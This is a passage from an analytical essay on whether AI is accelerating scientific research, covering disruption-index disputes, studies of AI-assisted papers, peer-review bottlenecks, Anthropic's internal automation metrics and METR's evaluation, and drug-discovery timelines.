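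*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall in the average to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. These entries became rarer as record-keeping improved, which pulled the average down. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 had references in the original document. When they removed the entries without references, the decline for papers disappeared.

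Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that about a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. That fifth included obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books, which have no references to record. They also removed every paper without references from the critics' own data and found that disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

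*Nature* published both sides in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. The critique's final title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026), is more cautious than the preprint's. Another announcement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears.

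A much smaller decline probably remains. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' correction to their own data, the score fell by 0.082 over 65 years, while the raw average in the physical sciences had fallen by 0.36. Other adjustments in the same model account for part of that difference.

Longer reference lists could also lower the score, as *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out. Suppose each paper that cites a discovery has a 5% chance of also citing any one of the discovery paper's references. If the discovery paper has 10 references, 60% of the papers citing it will cite none of them. If it has 40, only 13% will. Leaving R aside, the score drops from 0.20 to −0.74 for the same discovery. Park and colleagues adjusted for changes in citation practice, but chatbots could make the problem worse if they make it easier to find and cite earlier work.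 The index could then fall without research becoming less original.

It is also unclear how well the index tracks progress. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a blog post about a paper by Newig and thirteen co-authors, reports that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and researchers in different subfields talking past each other. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the AlphaFold paper doesn't score as disruptive on the index, even though AlphaFold led to a Nobel Prize.

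Park's and Bloom's data suggest that a gap between publications and progress opened long before today's AI systems existed. But Park's data end in 2010 and Bloom's in about 2015, so they can't show whether AI is widening the gap.

### What happens when scientists use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the best-known evidence about AI itself and the basis for the neuroscientist's argument in Persuasion. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 (0.75%) of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The most common methods in those papers were older kinds of machine learning, such as networks that classify images, so the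 results are weak evidence about the AI agents of 2026.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

These figures are associations, and they may mostly reflect who uses AI. A scientist in a rich laboratory with plenty of data may publish more and also be more likely to try AI. There is also a counting problem, similar to the one Renault and colleagues found in the study of chatbot adopters. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published an AI-assisted paper. If 1% of all papers used AI at random, an author of 5 papers would have a 5% chance of counting as an AI user, and an author of 100 papers would have a 63% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

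Hao and colleagues found much smaller differences when they made a fairer comparison. They took 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers, and matched them with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. In the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers and received 24.45% more citations. Even the 9.61% may be too high, because scientists who published little after their third year had fewer chances to use AI and were more likely to be in the comparison group. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

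The main figures also changed a lot between versions of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan quoted the earlier ones in Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators. Those figures were 67% more papers, three times as many citations and team leadership four years earlier.

### How to measure a range of topics

Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers and 1,000 others, since a larger group would reach farther by chance alone. They averaged the points in each group to find its centre, then measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

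range = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the centre. They repeated this 1,000 times with new samples. The median range of the AI-assisted papers was 4.63% smaller, and their range was smaller in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure refers to a distance, which has no simple conversion into a number of topics. It also compares AI-assisted papers with other papers, not a field before and after AI. If researchers add 1,000 AI-assisted papers to a field and keep writing everything they wrote before, the field covers at least as wide a range of topics as before. The range shrinks only if AI-assisted papers replace more varied ones. That could well happen, because AI use seems to help careers and is most common in topics with plenty of data, but this comparison can't show it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore overstate the finding when they tell the senators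 that fields became less diverse after adopting AI.

The study's other collective measure, follow-on engagement, captures whether researchers who build on the same paper also cite each other. If n papers cite an original paper and there are k citations among them, then

engagement = 2k / (n · (n − 1))

Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so 9 citations among them give an engagement of 20%. Hao and colleagues found 22% less engagement around AI-assisted papers, which would mean 7 citations instead of 9 in this example.

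They describe the result as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around popular topics and overlook each other's work. But the lack of citations between these researchers may also have a harmless explanation. The papers that cite an AI-assisted paper spread about 3.5% farther from it in topic than is typical for other work. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method, for example, have little reason to cite each other.

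### Are AI-assisted papers more creative?

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (June 2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about individual papers. They compared 697,551 papers from 2004 to 2024 that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. They defined creativity as a combination of novelty and impact, ranked every paper on both, and called the top tenth by average rank highly creative. They measured impact by citations over three and ten years, and novelty in two ways. A paper has recombinant novelty if it cites journals that researchers rarely cite together, and object novelty if it introduces a phrase that at least one other paper later uses.

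After adjusting for field, year, team size and other factors, Ding and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers were 10.3 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to be highly creative by the recombinant measure, and 4.8 to 5.6 points more likely by the object measure. The advantage varied with how researchers used AI. Using three years of citation data, they found that papers applying an existing AI tool had an advantage of 12.6 points on the recombinant measure but only 3.3 on the object measure. Papers that adapted an AI model to a particular problem had advantages of 10.3 and 10.1 points.

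The recombinant result may partly reflect which journals AI-based papers cite. A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite computer science journals alongside biology journals, which can look novel even if the biology is routine. New phrases are better evidence of new ideas, and by that measure ready-made tools help only a little. Citations also make up half of each score, and Castro-Torres and colleagues consider the extra citations to AI-based papers unwarranted.

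Both studies could be right. If a hundred teams apply the same method to different medical scans, each paper may combine sources that are unusual in medicine, while the papers still resemble each other.

### The checking bottleneck

A creative paper adds to knowledge only if it is right, and somebody has to check that. Suppose the reviewers in a field have H hours a year for P papers, so that each paper gets H/P hours. If the number of papers multiplies by k and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each paper gets

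H / (k · P) = (1/k) · (H/P)

If reviewers have 6,000 hours in total, they can spend 12 hours on each of 500 papers, or 3 hours on each of 2,000. Mathematics submissions to arXiv more than doubled in the year to September 2026. If authors sent all of them to journals and the reviewers' total hours didn't change, each paper would get less than half as much time as before.

Reviewers could instead keep spending 12 hours per paper and check only 500 of the 1,000. If 60% of the original 500 papers were sound but only 40% of the 1,000 are, reviewers who pick papers at random will find about 200 sound papers a year instead of 300. More output could then slow the growth of reliable knowledge.

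New authors can also become reviewers. At the growth rates of mathematics papers and authors in the first eight months of 2026, reviewing time per paper would fall by 25% if the pool of reviewers stayed fixed, but by 12% if reviewing hours grew as fast as the number of authors. AI could also make reviewing faster, which would offset some or all of the loss.

Kapoor and Narayanan told the senators that the volume of papers had stressed review systems "to the breaking point", but they gave no figures on reviewers. They have better evidence about errors, having collected flaws in more than 600 papers across 30 fields that used machine learning. One typical mistake is testing a model on data also used to train it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool. Castro-Torres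 and colleagues found that journals retract AI-based papers more often than others, except in some physical sciences and engineering fields. This could be because the papers contain more errors or because they attract closer scrutiny.

Public health datasets are especially easy to turn into papers, because anyone can test whether one recorded variable is associated with another. A researcher who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% significance threshold will find about 50 associations by chance, and each could become a paper. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study of 36 major health and biomedical datasets by Spick and colleagues. They forecast the number of papers from the trend before 2023, then compared the forecast with the actual number. According to the blog post, the results suggest that the rapid growth in formulaic papers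 may be systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

### Where a computer can do the checking

When proofs are written in Lean, the number of reviewers largely stops limiting how many mathematicians can trust, because a computer can check thousands of them. The First Proof project needed 30 experts to referee 39 solutions. At that ratio, OpenAI's 372 results from October would have needed about 290 experts. Proof checkers got through all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof within a day. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days.

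People still have to check the translation into Lean, judge whether a result is interesting and work out why it is true. These tasks take less time than checking every step, but the time available per paper still falls to 1/k of what it was.

In experimental fields, a computer can check much less. It can recalculate the statistics in a drug trial, but it can't confirm that the patients took the drug or that the researchers reported every result. Other scientists often have to repeat an experiment to find out whether a finding holds, and that takes much longer than writing a paper with AI.

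### Which fields have a good answer to the sceptics?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as just more output. Mathematicians posed the problem long before anyone could have chosen it to suit AI, and many experts had tried and failed to prove it. Nobody needs citation counts to see that the proof is an advance. Mathematicians now know that an important conjecture is true, though a sceptic can fairly object that a proof nobody understands adds less to knowledge than one that explains why the theorem is true. Smaller results had impressed mathematicians earlier in the year. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, quotes a January report in *New Scientist* that professionals were "stunned by the progress amateurs have made" on long-standing problems with AI tools.

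This reply applies to mathematics, theoretical computer science and some theoretical physics. For instance, according to cpwalker, physicists reported in February that GPT-5.2 had found a pattern in how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other. Physicists had studied the question for 40 years. The reply also applies to software flaws, which a computer can confirm too.

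These fields produce a small share of all papers. If submissions continue at their January to August pace, arXiv will receive about 70,000 mathematics papers in 2026, about 2.5% of the number of scientific articles published worldwide in 2022. Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics and computer science from their study, and more than half of the papers they studied are at least partly about medicine. The evidence that AI narrows research therefore comes from almost entirely different fields than the evidence that it solves old problems. AI could be adding important knowledge in mathematics while mainly increasing the number of papers in parts of health research.

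## Is AI speeding up research inside the AI companies?

Anthropic let outside researchers study its internal data. Its AI models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI was probably the main reason. This estimate is very uncertain, and the public can't check most of the evidence behind it.

The effect could be larger in AI companies than anywhere else because their product is also their research tool. Their researchers might use AI to build a better AI, which could then speed up work on the next one. If each model shortened the next one's development by a quarter, and the first took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third just under 7. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as neither achieved nor inevitable.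 This feedback loop could weaken if improvements keep getting harder to find.

Progress inside AI companies is also hard to see because the companies keep training methods out of the public optimisation records and can leave whole models unreleased. Anyone who tests only public models therefore sees this progress late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in November.

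### How Anthropic measures automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI. At AL0, people work without AI, and the next levels cover AI assistance. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved.

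To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into 542 categories, some broad and 378 as narrow as possible. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

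By this method, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude both gathers the evidence and rates it, so the same mistakes could affect both steps. The records may also be biased towards AI, because an agent usually leaves a log of every command it runs, while a researcher who spends a morning thinking about which experiment to try may leave no trace.

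The rise from under 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the change in people's work. Suppose an engineer had to correct Claude ten times per task in February and twice in August. The improvement could have been gradual, but the task would move from "collaborates" to "leads" at a single point. The share also can't keep growing this fast. Going from 1% to 26% in six months means doubling about every five and a half weeks, and at that pace Claude would have led all of the work by around November.

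### Share of work and speed of work

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But a share of work says little about speed. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

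1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI leads 26% of the work (s = 26%) and does that share twice as fast as people would (k = 2), the work as a whole goes 1.15 times as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other 74%. If Claude leads a task but takes as long as a person would, the work goes no faster.

This formula could also understate the true speedup. If AI led no tasks at a company but helped people do every task in half the time, the company would work twice as fast, yet its AL4 share would be zero.

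New tasks can also raise Claude's share of the work without making existing tasks any faster. Suppose staff still do the same 100 tasks as before at the same speed, and Claude leads 35 new ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26% of all the tasks. Anthropic drew its sample from July 2026, so it includes tasks that exist only because AI made them easy enough to do.

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a slow step limits a whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

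### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic's other measures suggest very different speeds. The spring figures in the table come from *When AI builds itself*, except the overall pace, which Anthropic judged in its system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report published with the model). The autumn code figures come from the company's October securities filing, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The other autumn figures come from METR's November report on Anthropic.

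| Measure | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | over 80% (May) | over 90% (September) |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) | over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Staff estimates of their output, compared with working without AI | about 4 times (March) | about 12 times (October) |
| Overall pace of AI progress, compared with earlier years | well under 2 times (April) | about 2 times (October) |

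Claude's share of the code is the least informative of the four. If engineers wrote a fifth as much code as before and Claude wrote the rest, its share would be 80% even though the company produced no more code in total.

The remaining spring figures can mostly be true at once. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, showed how with a simple economic model, though some of his colleagues disagree with its assumptions. He treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code C and other work O, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

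Y = C^β · O^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa also tried versions in which extra code can replace other work more easily or less easily, and most gave nearly the same answer.

Faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for this:

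overall speedup = U^0.55 · K^0.45

U is the factor by which output per researcher increases, and K is the factor by which computing power increases. Kwa holds computing power constant (K = 1) to isolate the effect of AI. With U = 2.8, the overall speedup is 1.8. Eight times as much code can therefore yield less than twice the progress. Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive.

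*When AI builds itself* says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment by METR, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, which is near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase becomes a 4.4-fold increase. By the same formulas, researchers would then be about 2.1 times as productive and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast.

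People also take on less valuable work when AI makes code easier to write. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid anyone to spend four years on those fixes, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

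Kwa thinks both effects are real but probably too small to bring the increase in researchers' productivity below twofold. His central estimate is about 2.5 times. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate of the overall effect. It estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast but that AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, experiments need chips, and some progress comes from training larger models.

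The fourfold staff estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's judgment in April that AI had brought it "well short" of a sustained doubling, because Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speedup of 2.1 when U = 4. Anthropic expected the true gain in staff output to be somewhat lower than fourfold.

The autumn code figure fits the model less well. In the model, 45 times as much code would make researchers 6.7 times as productive and overall progress 2.8 times as fast. That is within METR's October range of 1.3 to 3 but well above its central estimate of 2. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, but no estimate of overall progress rose by nearly as much. Either much of the new code is worth little, or the filing counts code differently from the earlier essay.

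### Why staff estimates are unreliable

People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but the 20% speedup they believed in was far outside that range.

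The trial used models from early 2025, so it is now mainly evidence about self-reports. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

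A trial can miss a large part of AI's effect if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of her time. If she keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving drops to 14%.

METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to help a lot. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. These speedups are small compared with the claims from Anthropic's staff, but the developers who relied most on AI were the most likely to be missing from the sample. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models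 speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Surveys inside Anthropic don't require people who will work without AI, but they have the weaknesses of self-reports. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

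The twelvefold estimate from October has similar weaknesses. It comes from informal Slack polls, which take almost no effort to answer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The estimate was also double what staff had reported a few months earlier. The increase could reflect better models, but people who hear every week that their company is speeding up may also raise their answers.

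Outsiders can look for signs of a speedup without asking the engineers. Epoch AI studied the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of contributors' days, the changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have helped. The measure doesn't show whether the changes were worth making.

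### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed comes from four METR researchers who worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 staff. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their main result, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

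This looks like acceleration in the strict sense, but a single jump could produce the same figure. If a score normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds an extra 9, that year's gain is 1.9 times the normal one, even if progress then returns to its old rate. According to thezvi, a single jump at Mythos fits the public models but not the unreleased ones. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

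METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That figure is close to the 1.8 from Kwa's formulas, but he used code figures from the spring, so the match may be partly luck.

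There are also reasons to think METR's figure is too high. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR used for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly against relying on benchmarks. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that models do much worse on messy real work than test results suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published enough detail, so his argument doesn't refute METR's finding that Anthropic's test scores rose faster. But it weakens the case that faster-rising scores mean faster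 progress on real work.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so METR could not publish that evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

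METR also depends on Anthropic's permission to do such work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, for this reason, critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on the company. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. But it has published at least one conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

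The missing evidence matters even more for predictions. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and it said it wasn't confident in its assessment. Outsiders can't check this part of the argument because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### How one speedup estimate becomes a forecast

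Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says that all its authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes the update as a response to METR's report, so the update probably adds little independent evidence about the speedup.

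An earlier update from 2026 shows how much such forecasts can depend on the starting estimate. For its simplest model, the AI Futures Project assumed that the part of the speedup above 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the speed at which people write code with AI today divided by their speed without it, and d is a doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set u₀ at 2. He treated 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. He also considered an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4 and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour. His figure is a judgement that combines very different kinds of evidence, including the self-reports that METR distrusts.

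Small differences in the starting speedup, u₀, can move the forecast by years. If the true value is 1.04, the part above 1 is 25 times smaller than if it is 2, and needs about 4.6 more doublings to reach any given level. With an example doubling time of six months, the forecast date would be 2.3 years later. Starting from 1.7 instead of 2 would delay it by only about three months. Better measurements would therefore be most useful for ruling out very small speedups, which METR's report makes much less likely at Anthropic.

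### Discoveries that the companies withhold

AI companies also make discoveries in other fields that they can't safely publish. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

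Even so, the announcement has some outside support. The US National Security Agency warned that week that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports.

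In July Anthropic had published less dangerous findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. If companies withhold dangerous findings, the public record will leave out some of the most important discoveries.

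Outsiders can't use the December statement as a data point. It doesn't say whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, so outsiders don't know whether to count one discovery or several. It also gives no dates, so they can't tell whether such discoveries are becoming more frequent.

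## Why might faster research not show in everyday life?

Even a large speedup in research could go unnoticed outside science for ten years or more. Most results take years to become something people use. An earlier discovery doesn't make the later steps faster, and companies need time to reorganise around new tools. Software is an exception, since users received many of the extra security fixes of 2026 within months.

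### The delay between a discovery and its use

Suppose research output doubles every d years and each result takes L years to reach users. What arrives today then comes from research done L years ago, when yearly output was

2^(−L/d)

of today's level. If output doubles every year and the delay is ten years, this is 2^(−10), or about a thousandth.

Economists and medical researchers have measured the delay between research and its practical effects, mostly for research done long before modern AI. In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large US firms and found an average of about seven years between an academic finding and the first sale of a product that depended on it. He counted only research from the 15 years before the product, which excludes longer delays. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), James Adams found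 a lag of roughly 20 years between academic papers and their effect on industries' productivity. In medicine, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found that several studies estimate an average of 17 years from research to practice, although the studies use different start and end points.

The table shows what share of today's research rate would be reaching users if results took 7, 10 or 17 years to arrive. A doubling time of 2.2 years is the strong reading of Weil's "25 years in five", and 11 years is roughly the doubling time implied by growth in paper counts between 2016 and 2022.

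| Delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.2 years | Doubling every 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.8% | 11% | 64% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 4% | 53% |
| 17 years | 0.0008% | 0.5% | 34% |

A constant delay postpones growth without slowing it. If research output had doubled every year for decades, the number of new products would also double every year, and people would notice. A delay of L years can therefore hide only growth that began less than L years ago. Such a delay could plausibly hide growth from AI, because with a ten-year delay the new products of 2026 come from research done in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

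The delay before a result reaches users also varies, and short delays matter most when growth begins. Suppose the world produced 100 results a year until two years ago, when output began doubling every year, so that it now produces 400. A tenth of the results reach users after one year and the rest after ten. This year, users receive 20 of last year's 200 results and 90 of the 100 from ten years ago, 110 in total. Research output has quadrupled, but users receive only 10% more results than before, and the whole increase comes from the tenth with short delays. If the strong claim is right, the first effects should therefore appear in fields like software, where few steps separate a result from its use.

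### When only some steps get faster

The formula for the limit on how much Claude can speed up Anthropic's research, 1/(1 − s + s/k), applies to any project whose steps are done one after another. If AI does half of the work (s = 50%) ten times as fast (k = 10), the whole project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

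At the drug company Enveda, manufacturing paperwork had taken up to 75% of some chemists' time. Claude cut the time for checking one set of documents from more than 25 hours to under three, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If Claude saved as much on all of that paperwork, those chemists would get through their work up to about three times as fast. But patients would get a medicine sooner only if its development had been waiting for the chemists.

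How much time the remaining steps take depends on the field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and included scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. According to the summary in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would grow up to 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. By the simple formula, a 15- or 16-fold limit means that only 6% to 7% of the work can't be sped up by AI. In a field where half of the work is physical, output could at most double.

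The same study suggests that researchers use AI least for physical work. An AI model scored research tasks by how well AI could do them in theory. Relative to the time they spend on each task, researchers used Claude two to four times as much for the top fifth and hardly at all for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about physical work in laboratories and in the field, because earlier studies had looked only at AI use at a desk.

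Some slow steps in research have little to do with thinking or lab work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists ethics approvals for research on people and animals, biosafety approvals and legal agreements between universities, which all take many months. Hiring is slow, and getting a visa or revising a paper for a journal can take years. AI could help with the paperwork, but researchers spend much of this time waiting for other people to decide.

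The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, which is too pessimistic in the long run. A company with more good drug candidates than it can test has a reason to pay for more trials, and a regulator can change its rules. AI can also help a laboratory choose better candidates for the tests it can run.

### Drug discovery: faster starts, but no approvals yet

In drug discovery, for example, researchers published 431 papers on AI in 2018 and 3,311 in 2025. The yearly number grew by an average of 34% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. But as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

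AI has shortened the earliest stage of drug development. Across 22 candidates, the biotech company Insilico Medicine took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate for preclinical testing, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

Some of the time saved comes from working in China, though. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that getting a candidate from discovery to development usually takes about four and a half years. Working in China removes roughly two of them, and adding AI brings the total down to as little as 9 to 12 months, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026). By these figures, AI itself shortens the process from about two and a half years to about one.

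Suppose human trials and regulatory review then take another 7.5 years. The ordinary route takes 12 years in total, and the route with both China and AI takes 8.5, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the company was already working in China, AI shortens the route from 10 years to 8.5, which makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

#### Do AI-discovered drugs fail less often?

A higher success rate would be worth more than a faster start, because most drugs that enter human trials fail. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with the alternative in a larger group.

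AI-discovered drugs succeeded in 80% to 90% of Phase I trials and 40% of Phase II trials, according to a 2024 peer-reviewed analysis cited in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The investment-data firm PitchBook used the same percentages, while PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent Phase II figure of 45%. How far these rates exceed those of ordinary drugs depends on which ordinary drugs are used for comparison.

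| Group | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | 80–90% | 40% |
| AI-focused biotechs, 2026 figure in PYMNTS | – | 45% |
| Industry average according to PitchBook | 40–65% | 29% |
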